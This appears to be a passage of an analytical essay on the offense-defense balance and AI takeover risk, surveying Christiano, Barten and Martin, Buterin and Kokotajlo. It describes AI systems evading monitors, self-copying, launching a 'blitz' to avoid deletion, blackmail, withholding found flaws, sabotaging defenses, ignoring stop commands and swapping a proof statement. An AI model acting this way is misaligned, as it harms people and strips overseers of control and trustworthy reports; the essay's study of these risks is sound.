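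This depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins them a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning influence whose holders can decide later what to do with it. To find such strategies, the humans need an aligned AI that looks for good plans in the same way, but they don't have to spy on the unaligned AI and copy its moves. For example, if founding a drug company would make the unaligned AI rich, the aligned AI can found one too, and the profits go to its human owners.

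Christiano thinks the strategy-stealing assumption is not exactly true but is close enough to be a useful starting point, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may be unable to build aligned AI, which would leave them with no aligned AI to carry out the strategies they copy. Another is that humans want things other than long-run influence. If an AI with 1 percent of the resources devotes all of them to gaining influence, and humans use only a tenth of theirs that way, the AI might end up with about 10 percent of the influence.

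Offense dominance isn't on the list, but some of the failures on it become much more serious if attack is cheap. In one, 99 percent of the world's agents hold one set of values and 1 percent hold another. The minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy this strategy because it would be threatening to destroy what it wants to keep. Christiano has no firm view of how serious this is but can imagine it being "a big deal". In a related failure, an AI that cares only about making paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague, while its opponents depend on living people.

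Cheap attack makes such a threat hard to resist. Suppose stopping an attack takes 100 times the resources of launching it, and the minority puts its entire 1 percent of the world's resources into one attack. The majority would need 100 percent of the world's resources to stop it, but has only 99 percent. If defense took the same resources as attack, the majority would need only 1 percent.

Lukas Finnveden points out in a comment on Christiano's post that the underlying argument, Taylor's, applies to zero-sum games, in which one side's loss is always another's gain. Competition for market share is roughly zero-sum, so copying a rival's methods is a sensible response. But a pandemic makes nearly everyone worse off, so if a rogue AI released one, 99 groups of humans who copied it would only kill more people.

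However, Christiano points out that a large coalition can stop a minority from doing something bad without copying it. This seems right where the coalition can act before the attack. Protecting a whole population from an unknown virus may cost far more than making the virus, but shutting down the data center where a rogue AI runs could cost very little. Similarly, arresting a bomber is cheaper than bombproofing a city. So prevention may be cheap even when defense costs much more than attack. But prevention requires finding the attacker, which would become much harder once copies of the AI were running on hacked computers in many countries.

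### One weak field can be enough

In *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a July 2025 post written partly with the help of AI, Otto Barten and Sammy Martin ask whether AI systems that do what their operators intend could protect the world from a system capable of taking it over. They favor several imperfect layers of defense, each covering some of the holes in the others.

Their worked example is an invented logistics system called LogiCore-7, which passes its safety tests despite a hidden aim of increasing its own control. After release, it copies itself into neighboring systems under the pretext of making the network more reliable, and it breaks into the control systems of partner warehouses. The safety tests missed the hidden aim, but security software detects strange encrypted traffic, and a separate monitor detects that the system is using too much computing power. Human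 operators cut the system off from the network before it can do more.

Barten and Martin also explain how such a scheme could break down. Their "single domain theorem" holds that if offense can beat defense in just one domain, and winning there is sufficient for takeover, then offense defeats the defense as a whole. The domains might include hacking, manipulating people and inventing new weapons. "Theorem" is too strong a word, since the conclusion follows almost directly from the meaning of "sufficient", but the argument does highlight a difference between layers and domains. Each added layer helps the defender, as does each added step in an attack, while each added domain gives the attacker another way to win. If an attacker can choose among six domains and the defense in each has an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all six hold is only 53 percent.

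The theorem is a strong objection to relying on separate defenses for each field, because a world with excellent computer security and poor protection against pandemics would still be exposed. The theorem is a weaker objection to defenses aimed at the AI itself. The monitors that caught LogiCore-7 tracked its network traffic and computing use, and both might have looked suspicious whichever field it planned to attack.

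The risk also depends on whether winning in one domain is enough for takeover. Barten and Martin say it is unclear how strong an AI would have to be in a single domain to take over, though they think the ability to make an incredibly deadly bioweapon would plausibly be enough. That ability would be enough for mass killing, but not necessarily for governing the world afterward.

Barten and Martin stress that the law also puts defenders at a disadvantage. If an AI works for a company or a government, courts can punish the people it acts for. A private security firm may have few legal options outside its clients' servers. Police can act only within their own territory and only after someone breaks a law, so they would have no grounds to stop an AI that gained power through legal persuasion alone. An army can operate abroad, but the target country may treat that as an act of war. By contrast,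 a rogue AI can run on any server it can hack and hire people with stolen money.

Defenders also have advantages that the attacker lacks, including legitimate money, staff, public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. Barten and Martin don't claim to know which side gains more. Governments could loosen the rules for defensive AI, but Barten and Martin warn that this could itself be a threat or make life worse for citizens. The legal handicap applies equally to fighting human criminals, so it is a reason to worry about attackers in general and doesn't make a rogue AI more dangerous than a terrorist group.

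They rate biology as strongly offense-dominant and computer security as moderately so, and leave persuasion and economic competition largely undecided. They call these estimates speculative and conclude that the overall balance "remains uncertain". In a later comment, Barten adds that there is no consensus and that people should plan for both possibilities.

### Weaknesses that only people have

A state that invents a new weapon can expect its rivals to copy it, so it has a strong reason to develop a defense as well. This may help explain why the balance between attack and defense among states has seemed fairly stable over time. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, a reply to the writer Maxwell Tabarrok, argues that an AI might not need a defense against its own weapons. Its example is an AI that makes the air unbreathable. People would need enormously expensive sealed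 environments to survive, and most would probably die anyway. The AI doesn't breathe, so it would lose little, provided that it no longer needed human workers.

The same post gives two more reasons not to rely on the historical record. The balance between attack and defense is specific to a pair of opponents, so wars between states may be a poor guide to a war between humans and machines. An AI would also need an advantage only once. Stronger neighbors have conquered or wiped out many societies, and the conqueror's later need to defend itself did not help them.

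For the ranking argument, this suggests that some attacks could take fewer resources for a rogue AI than for a human group. People who want to survive their own attack need a vaccine, a shelter or a weapon they can aim. The difference is largest for governments, which have a population to protect, and much smaller for terrorists who are willing to die, since they don't need a defense either.

Machines also have weaknesses. Christiano notes that an AI would rely on complex infrastructure, which might be more or less of a liability than humanity's reliance on living ecosystems. As *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* emphasizes, chips need a constant supply of electricity, which people can live without. The same essay argues that humans would notice an AI building an army of ordinary robots and attack before the army was finished. Until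 an AI could replace human workers, people could bomb its data centers or cut off their power.

### Destroying and taking over

If a $1 million weapon killed everyone, the power grid would fail soon afterward because nobody would be left to run it. Whether such a cheap weapon is useful depends on what its owner wants.

| Who has the weapon | What they could do with it |
|---|---|
| A person who wants everyone dead | Use it and succeed |
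| A person who wants to rule | Threaten to use it |
| A rogue AI that depends on human workers | Threaten to use it |
| A rogue AI that can maintain itself | Use it and survive |

For an AI that still depends on the grid, using the weapon would be what AI Impacts, a research group, calls a "potential murder-suicide". Power-seeking is supposed to be dangerous because power helps with almost any goal, but an AI that caused its own shutdown would have no power. Byrnes makes the same point and concludes that a dependent AGI would probably not wipe out humanity by accident. It could still do so if a human programmer wanted it to, which would count as misuse if harm is classified by who directs it.

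Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, notes that some people would like to kill everyone to end suffering, and that they could build AI systems with the same goal. Christiano agrees that anyone who wants a barren universe has an advantage over everyone else. Such a person needs to win only once and doesn't have to keep anything running afterward.

So while AI depends on people, making this weapon cheaper raises the risk of misuse much more than the risk of misalignment. Estimates of how long this dependence will last differ. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient AI", meaning AI that runs its own factories, mines and robots and can grow without any human labor. Such an AI could keep its power plants running even if a plague killed everyone. Noah Smith expects AI to need people for physical work for years. Byrnes also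 expects the dependence to last years, but finds that alarming because the protection may not last for decades. An AI might also try to end its dependence sooner by storing fuel or building its own power supply.

A plague that makes people depend on the attacker for a cure, like Sable's virus in the scenario that Barak retells, leaves workers alive and makes them obedient, so it is useful both to an aspiring dictator and to an AI that still depends on human workers. Hacking tools that steal money or seize machinery are useful to both for the same reason. A plague of this kind probably costs more than an attack that only destroys, because the attacker must develop a cure as well as a disease and control who receives it. The low cost of killing people is therefore not evidence that controlling them is equally cheap.

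Cheap attack can even make it harder for a rogue AI to hold power after a takeover, because the AI would have to defend its power lines, chip factories and data centers against human sabotage. It could avoid this problem by killing or disarming everyone who might resist, or by using weapons that hurt people but not machines. Pathogens are such weapons, so offense dominance in biology would help the AI keep power.

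### Whether a rogue AI could be deterred

An AI that has to keep running to reach its goals should be easier to deter than a suicidal terrorist, because it has something to lose and the terrorist may not. Suppose an AI values being left alone 20 percent as much as a successful takeover, and expects its operators to delete it if an attempt fails. It then has no reason to try unless its chance of success is above 20 percent.

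Cheap attack weakens this protection by raising the AI's chance of success. If a new kind of weapon raised that chance from 5 percent to 30 percent, an attempt that had looked foolish would become worthwhile to the AI, even though its aims had not changed.

The protection disappears if the AI expects its operators to delete it anyway, because any chance of success is then better than waiting. Barten and Martin call this a "blitz", an early assault by an AI that might be superhuman at hacking but lacks deep strategic judgment. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who says a model facing replacement within months may have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance of beating us". Such an AI might attack power and communications networks, try to get someone to make a known pathogen, or blackmail people into building robots for it. Barten and Martin add that an AI might attack because it overestimates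 its chances or has some smaller goal than taking over the world.

A blitz doesn't have to succeed to be catastrophic. If attack is expensive, a failed attempt might do limited damage and serve as a warning. If a pathogen is cheap to make and contagious, millions of people could die even if the AI loses. A blitz would also make the threat of mutual destruction more believable. An AI that expects to keep running would be bluffing if it threatened to destroy the grid it runs on, but one that expects deletion has much less to lose by carrying out the threat.

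Deterrence also requires defenders to be able to find what they are threatening. They can switch off a system in a known data center, but they can't credibly threaten one that has hidden copies of itself. They may not even know that a system has gone rogue.

### If the AI is far ahead

Some people think the offense-defense balance matters little because a sufficiently superior AI would win regardless. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, comes close to this view in a comment on Barten and Martin's post. He thinks the defenses they describe could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence that can invent and plan at a superhuman level. He thinks the defenses would improve safety for months to years, and that the only viable long-term strategies are probably to stop others from getting AGI or to have a benevolent party take over.

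The simple model supports part of this. A rogue AI with a thousandth of the world's resources and 10,000 times the defenders' capability gets through in every row of the table, including the one where defense takes a tenth of the resources that attack does. The balance between attack and defense affects the outcome only at lower levels of capability, where the rogue AI would win in some rows and lose in others.

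But capability in the model is relative to that of the defenders, who may also have advanced AI. If several developers have systems of similar strength and most of them are aligned, the rogue AI might be little or no better than its opponents. It would then need cheap attack to make up for its lack of resources. The claim that a superior AI would win whether or not attack is cheap therefore depends partly on one system getting far ahead of all the others, or on the others not being on our side.

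Another argument is that attack already has such an advantage over defense that a catastrophe wouldn't require superintelligence. A commenter on the reply to Tabarrok says the technology to make the planet unfit for civilization already exists, and that the defense so far has been to persuade people not to use it. The post's author replies that the balance still matters, because we need to know whether people could keep control of nuclear weapons if an AI tried to seize them. Byrnes thinks it may already be borderline possible for one ambitious, charismatic and methodical person to release a disease 100 times deadlier than COVID-19, or to trick nuclear warning systems into starting a war. He suspects humanity has survived largely because the people most capable of this haven't tried.

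If that hunch is correct, both risks are higher. An AI with roughly human abilities could cause a catastrophe, and AI could also make the same attacks possible for people who are less capable but more willing. However, a human-level AI would still need electricity and people to maintain its machines, so it would have less reason than a mass murderer to carry out the most destructive attacks.

The effect of cheap attack on estimates of misalignment risk depends on how quickly AI improves. If systems went from slightly better than people to thousands of times better within a few weeks, whether attack was cheaper than defense would rarely decide the outcome. Someone who expects this has little reason to raise their estimate because attack is cheap, though they may already consider misalignment a larger danger than misuse. If the same progress took ten years, a rogue AI could win only where attack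 was cheap for a long period, and it might still need human workers for much of that time.

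## When the defense itself runs on AI

Companies may use AI to find flaws in their software, health agencies to design vaccines, and utilities to run their networks. The cost of defense would then depend partly on whether those systems do what their owners want. If a company's AI hides some of the flaws it finds, the company gets less protection for its money, and an ordinary criminal who knows nothing about the AI could exploit those flaws. Misalignment can therefore make attack cheaper for people as well as for rogue AI systems.

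Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of zero days, the flaws that only the attacker has found, shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a human attacker finds 90 of them. The table compares an honest defensive AI with one that doesn't report ten of the flaws it finds.

| Flaws the defender's AI finds | Zero days if it reports them all | Zero days if it withholds ten |
|---|---|---|
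| 50 | 45 | 54 |
| 90 | 9 | 18 |
| 99 | 0.9 | 9.9 |

Withholding ten flaws gives the attacker a fifth more zero days against a poorly defended program, but eleven times as many against the best-defended one. For the best-defended program, it also raises the ratio of defense effort to attack effort from about 1 to about 11. The defender spends 99 units of effort searching in either case, but an attacker needs 100 units to expect one zero day if the defender has fixed 99 flaws, and only about 9 if the defender has fixed 89.

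A model that skips the hardest files and reports them as checked would do the same kind of damage as one that is plotting against someone. Barak lists laziness and dishonesty among the failings of current models.

Owners who suspect a problem can pay people to check the AI's work, but that makes defense more expensive too. Attackers can check their tools more easily. A hacker needs only one attack that works and can test it by running it, whereas a defender wants to know that no serious flaw remains, which no single test can establish. Attackers have less of this advantage in biology, because a terrorist can't easily find out whether a pathogen designed by an AI would spread.

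### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who forecasts AI progress, debated in July 2025 whether defenders would have AI they could rely on. Kokotajlo had published the scenario *AI 2027* that April with Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, the United States races China to build superhuman AI, and an AI called Consensus-1 ends up controlling the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities and later triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

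In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin leaves aside whether superhuman AI will arrive as soon as the scenario predicts and whether it would be dangerous by default. He objects that, in the scenario, the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. Because the scenario also includes cures for cancer and even aging by 2029, Buterin thinks its world should be much harder to attack.

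Several of the biological defenses he has in mind are already under development, including filtered air and ultraviolet light, devices that detect infections within hours, and treatments that strengthen the immune system. He guesses that better air could cut transmission fourfold, early warnings threefold and even a crude immune boost 1.5-fold, which multiply to an 18-fold reduction. He puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20 times or more, and says this would stop even measles from spreading. Epidemiologists commonly estimate that one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold reduction would be enough but a tenfold one would not. The multiplication also assumes that nearly everyone adopts all three measures.

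Sensors that detect unknown viral sequences in the environment could reveal the quiet spread before anyone fell ill. Buterin admits that his biological defenses don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules.

He acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than many experts. If everyone has AI tools that find flaws, he expects developers to find and fix them before releasing their software. Some flaws would remain because human intentions are complicated, and others because people won't pay for high security where little is at stake. He thinks neither reason applies to whether an attacker can take over a machine that keeps people alive. He also points out that if 100 million superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code for such a machine, superintelligence would be much weaker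 than the scenario assumes.

An AI might also persuade people that they don't need defenses. To counter this, Buterin proposes a less centralized internet and personal AI that runs on the user's own device and acts in the user's interest. He cites Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the phone. He argues that it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and programmers to have such help, since they make the decisions that matter most.

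These defenses could still fail if Consensus-1 controlled security forces everywhere, could hack every country's defenses at once, or dominated the information people receive. Buterin therefore claims only that people can influence whether the leading AI can wipe them out. Even a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that was already powerful. If he is right, helping one well-meaning company win the race could make everyone less safe, because nobody else could resist if that company's AI turned out to be misaligned.

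### How many independent developers there must be

Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay with his own comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agrees that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could prepare countermeasures against any particular attack, including a biological one, but he doubts that such a rival would exist. He expects the leading companies to absorb their competitors or drive them out of business. The misaligned AIs and their offshoots would then be the only developers left to make Buterin's medical devices, and they would sabotage any device that threatened their plans.

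He has a similar answer to the proposal for personal AI. In the scenario, the only company close behind the leading American developer is a Chinese one whose AI is also misaligned, and American officials wouldn't trust its systems anyway.

Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment, argues in a comment on Kokotajlo's post that AIs would produce all the new defenses in the scenario, and that the best AIs are allied with one another. If a defense would block their takeover, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version.

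Tom Davidson, another AI risk researcher, thinks the AIs might give themselves away by doing this. He suggests that a company ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train against it. Kokotajlo replies that the AI could present many impressive defensive projects and leave out those that would stop it. He compares the company's staff to the public today, which doesn't want OpenAI to gain unaccountable power but can't agree on which missing safeguards are evidence of bad intent. Lukas Finnveden answers that OpenAI would probably give in if the government and most of civil society pressed it. Kokotajlo concedes that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI, but he expects its leaders to trust it.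 The test therefore depends on leaders suspecting an AI that appears to work well.

Cleaner air and faster detection of new viruses protect people against a terrorist's pathogen as well as one made by an AI. An AI that kept these defenses weak for its own purposes would therefore also increase the risk of misuse, even if it had no wish to help terrorists.

Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how close the rivals would have to be. Kokotajlo fears a six-month lead would be too much for defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to take more than three months. Davidson thinks a six-month lag would be fine, because building physical infrastructure on the scale a takeover needs would take years.

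A six-month gap can also grow in importance as AI improves faster. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin himself explained that if every developer's AI grows exponentially, the ratio between them stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. Suppose a leader's capability grows as $12/(12-t)$, where $t$ is the time in months, and a rival follows the same path six months later. The ratio between them is then

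$$\frac{18-t}{12-t}$$

The leader is 1.5 times as capable as the rival at the start, twice as capable after six months and seven times as capable after eleven. Buterin doubted in the interview that developers would stay close in capability in such a race. His reply to *AI 2027* depends on them staying close, or at least on defenders having time to build defenses before the gap becomes too wide.

Buterin's argument therefore requires at least one developer that has trustworthy AI, isn't too far behind the leader, and is outside the leader's control. Kokotajlo's pessimism requires that no such developer exist, whether because one company has pulled ahead, the rivals have merged, or all the leading systems are misaligned. The number of companies matters less than whether their failures are independent. Suppose each of five developers has a 20 percent chance of building an aligned system. If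 the chances are independent, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one succeeds. If all five succeed or fail together, the chance is still 20 percent. Demski suspects that even hundreds of companies would resemble one another, since they would train AI with similar methods on similar data.

However, several misaligned systems might not cooperate. Finnveden thinks they would probably overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson replies that any one of them could expose the others, and that people can offer it a deal backed by legal institutions, while conspirators breaking the law have less reason to believe one another's promises. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argues that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they were no longer useful.

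Kokotajlo also concedes that the result could be a messy war instead of the clean massacre in his scenario, and that slower AI progress would help defenders. But he argues that a country could survive the first strike and still lose the war. France, for example, could secure its power grid against hackers and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. He hopes instead for international control of AI development, which he thinks could work even if offense generally beats defense. His later proposal, "Plan A", would have the United States and China agree to slow down (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

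### When misuse produces a rogue AI

Human attackers can also create rogue AI. For example, an extortion gang could bribe an employee to copy a company's best model. Even if the company had aligned the model well, monitored it and kept the ability to switch it off, these safeguards would not protect the stolen copy, because the monitors would stay on the company's servers and the gang could retrain the model. The gang could train it to break into businesses, collect ransoms and spend the money on more computing power. To stop the police from shutting it down, the gang could also train it to ignore any stop command that might be fake and to keep spare copies on hacked machines.

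Months later the agent attacks a hospital network. The gang fears the attention and orders it to stop, but the agent treats the order as a police trick and carries on. The earlier extortion was misuse, since the gang directed it. Once the agent disobeys, it is a rogue AI, and a later catastrophe would count toward the misalignment estimate even though it began with a crime.

Good alignment work at the original developer may not keep the risk low, because thieves could steal the model and lose control of it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model has a 0.2 percent chance each year of escaping through the developer's own mistakes. Suppose also that thieves have a 5 percent chance of stealing it each year, that one in ten would set up a self-sustaining agent, and that half of those would lose control of it. Theft then adds 0.25 percentage points, which more than doubles the risk.

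Making attacks easier doesn't generally make AI systems more likely to have bad aims, but model theft is an exception. Stealing a model may require breaking into a computer network, so if hacking is easier than defending against it, thieves will obtain more models and some will retrain them. The attack that eventually causes a catastrophe might be in a field other than hacking.

Most people who alter a model won't produce a rogue AI. Yonathan Arbel, commenting on Kokotajlo's post, notes that hobbyists already release "uncensored" versions of many models. Removing refusals usually makes a model more obedient to the person running it, and so a more dangerous tool. It becomes likely to escape control only if someone also gives it lasting aims and the means to keep itself running, or if the retraining has unintended effects.

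Developers can make a stolen model less useful by never teaching it certain skills. According to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI left advanced offensive hacking out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model, and Buterin supported the decision. A thief can remove a model's refusals fairly easily, but would need data and computing power to teach it a missing skill. Leaving a skill out would also limit what the model could do if it went rogue on its own.

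### Defenses that need little trust in AI

Trust in AI matters least for defenses that people can test for themselves and that keep working when no AI is running. Air filtration satisfies both conditions. If an infected person breathes out virus at a steady rate $E$ in a room of volume $V$, and clean air replaces the air in the room $n$ times an hour, the concentration settles at about

$$C = \frac{E}{nV}$$

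Raising $n$ from 2 to 8 cuts the concentration to a quarter, which matches Buterin's guess for better air. A filter catches particles by their physical properties, so it makes no difference who designed it. Viliam, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, suggests that a hostile AI could supply filters that stop every virus except its own. That would be hard with a simple mechanical filter, since anyone with a particle counter can check which particle sizes get through. It would be easier with a "smart" system whose software could turn the fans off. Filters also don't protect against poisoned water or armed drones.

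A stockpile of masks or food requires even less trust in AI if people filled it before anyone had built a capable AI. They can count the contents, test samples and hand out the supplies without a computer. Stockpiled vaccines and drugs are less dependable, since an attacker can choose a pathogen they don't cover. A city that lets an AI system plan deliveries would also have to trust that system during the emergency.

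Formally verified software is a more complicated case. Formal verification means writing a computer-checkable proof that a program has some property. An untrusted AI can write both the program and the proof, because the checker rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects people to stop reading AI-written code for this reason, much as they don't read the machine code that a compiler produces. They would still have to read the statement that the AI has proved, because a valid proof can be about the wrong thing. In *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?* (2026), Buterin reports that an AI model once replaced the statement he had asked it to prove with another, to make its job easier. The subtitle of *Asking the Right Question* (2026), *Formal Methods as Scalable Oversight*, describes the hope that people will need to check only whether the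 formal statement is the one they meant.

That check can be difficult. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports Buterin's warning that a definition of security can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important. In his essay, Buterin also describes a partly verified cryptographic library that gave different keys and signatures on different machines because its developers hadn't finished the proofs for one part of the code. Even a complete proof may not cover an attacker who reads a secret key from fluctuations in a chip's power use. Other proofs assume that nobody can break a particular cryptographic scheme, an assumption that AI might weaken, according to Ishtiaque (2026) in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*.

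A harder problem, raised by Ruthenis, is that a superintelligence could exploit bugs in the proof checker or mislead people about what a statement means. Running each proof through several independently written checkers would help with the bugs, but people could still be misled. Verification is therefore most reliable where the statement is short. Buterin suggests concentrating it on a small "secure core", such as part of an operating system, and confining the rest of the software so that its failures can't spread.

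A vaccine that an AI designs during an outbreak requires more trust in the AI than these defenses do, but not full trust. Doctors can test it in trials without understanding the design, but the disease spreads during the trials. An AI that defends a network minute by minute needs the most trust, because it has to act before anyone can check its decisions.

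## How spread multiplies careless developers and uncontrolled agents

The second premise of the ranking argument is that capable AI will reach many people. Supporters worry mostly about the terrorists and criminals among them, but those are a small part of what proliferation adds. It also adds careless developers and agents that run unsupervised, such as a program that a company starts on Friday evening and checks on Monday. Such an agent isn't yet uncontrolled, but if it acts against its operators over the weekend, nobody is there to stop it.

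These counts can grow at very different rates. Suppose ten thousand people download an open-weight model, and this adds one user who wants to commit mass murder, 500 careless developers, and 10,000 unwatched agents, 20 for each careless developer. These numbers are invented, and the malicious user could still be the greatest danger, since most unwatched agents will do nothing worse than waste money. But anyone who cites spread as a reason to fear misuse should also consider how it affects the other two counts.

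### One failure among many

Suppose that $n$ actors each have a chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe, and that their failures are independent. Each actor avoids causing one with probability $1-p$, so the chance that at least one of them fails is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1 percent, the chance of a catastrophe is 9.6 percent with 10 actors and 63.4 percent with 100. With 1,000 actors, a catastrophe is almost certain. To keep the risk near 10 percent while the number of developers grows from 10 to 100, each developer would have to cut its own risk to about a tenth.

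Newcomers may well be less safe than established developers, because they have smaller budgets and less experienced staff. If ten established developers each have a 1 percent chance of failure and ninety newcomers each have a 2 percent chance, the chance that at least one fails rises to about 85 percent.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Spread can be dangerous even if every developer is conscientious. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. Any member can take some step alone, and each relies on their own judgment of whether it is a good idea. Even if the step is harmful, a member who overestimates its value by enough will take it. This is more likely in larger groups, and the paper calls the problem the unilateralist's curse. For example, many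 people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia before a grazier named Thomas Austin did so in 1859. He reportedly said that a few could do little harm, but the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

In their model, each member's estimate is the true value of the step, $V^*$, plus a random error. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that one member mistakes a harmful step for a good one is

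$$p = 1 - F(-V^*)$$

The formula for at least one failure uses this $p$. The table applies the model to developers who are deciding whether to release an agent that works without supervision. It assumes that their errors follow a normal distribution and measures the harm in standard deviations of those errors.

| True harm of the release | 1 developer | 4 developers | 10 developers | 100 developers |
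|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% | 82% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 2% | 9% | 21% | 90% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 13% |

A group of ten developers will rarely release something plainly disastrous, but one of them will probably release something moderately harmful. With a hundred developers, a release twice as harmful becomes likely. Competition should make this worse, because developers in the model care only about the common good, whereas a real company keeps the profit from a release and shares the harm with everyone else.

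People who understand the curse can correct for it by demanding a larger margin before they act. In one version of the model, each member of a group of two should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54, and in a group of four, only if they estimate it at more than 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, argues on similar grounds that the curse is not an inherent flaw of agents. That holds for rational agents who know how many others face the same choice, but a developer who expects to lose customers by waiting has less reason to make the correction.

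Another post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects to Bostrom and colleagues' proposal that people become less willing to act alone. It says they concede that history doesn't clearly support this remedy. Discouraging people from acting alone would also have prevented some useful things. The objection is strongest for reversible steps. Bostrom and colleagues note that the problem is worse when a step is irreversible, and publishing a model's parameters is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

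### When developers share a flaw

If Demski is right that even hundreds of companies would build similar systems, their failures won't be independent. In the extreme case, they all use one method and fail together if it is flawed, so the risk of at least one failure is the same for a hundred developers as for one.

The table shows how the risk of at least one failure depends on the cause of failure when each developer has a 1 percent chance of failing.

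| Cause of each developer's failure | 1 developer | 10 developers | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own mistakes | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| Half its own mistakes, half a shared flaw | 1% | 5.4% | 39.7% |
| A shared flaw | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the bottom row, which looks safest, any failure affects every developer. If failures are independent, one or two developers out of a hundred might lose control of their systems while the rest still have AI they can use for defense. A shared flaw leaves nobody with trustworthy AI. Independent failures are worse if a single rogue AI can cause a catastrophe, which is more likely when attack is cheaper than defense. A shared flaw is worse if defenders can contain a few rogue systems.

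Everyone who runs a copy of an open-weight model inherits the flaws of the original, so a thousand more copies don't make it more likely that the model has bad aims. But each person decides separately what access to give the model and whether to watch it. A model that rarely breaks rules may do no damage on ten well-run networks, but among ten thousand networks somebody will probably give it a chance to cause harm.

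### How fast capability spreads

The number of people who could run a dangerous model depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *Epoch AI's Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025, so the gap hasn't closed steadily. It also reports that models that fit on consumer graphics cards catch up to a given level of frontier capability within a year or less.

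The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* put it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks. On these, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated, using its own measure of hacking ability, that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind.

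The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models*, another LessWrong post, finds that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed US models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint test by the two institutes in which Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the US leaders. AISI also cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

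A low price can increase the number of agents as much as a release does. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. $10,000 would therefore buy about 120 attempts with Opus, 220 with GLM-5.2 or 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is a weaker model. The developer of a closed model can monitor those attempts and ban the user, but a developer that has published a model's parameters can do neither for copies that other people run.

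### What a head start is worth

If the most advanced developers discover dangers months before anyone else, they could use the time to prepare. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why they should usually have this head start. They describe the performance of a model as

$$\text{performance} = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where $i$ is the money spent on training, $f_h$ converts money into computation, and $f_a$ converts computation into performance. Better chips improve $f_h$ and better algorithms improve $f_a$. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy, and by 2021 it cost $5.

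As the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls, more developers can afford it, and each developer gets better performance for the same money. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. The largest investors therefore tend to encounter each new ability first, including dangerous ones such as finding flaws in software. They can warn governments and use their better models to build defenses before weaker developers gain the same abilities.

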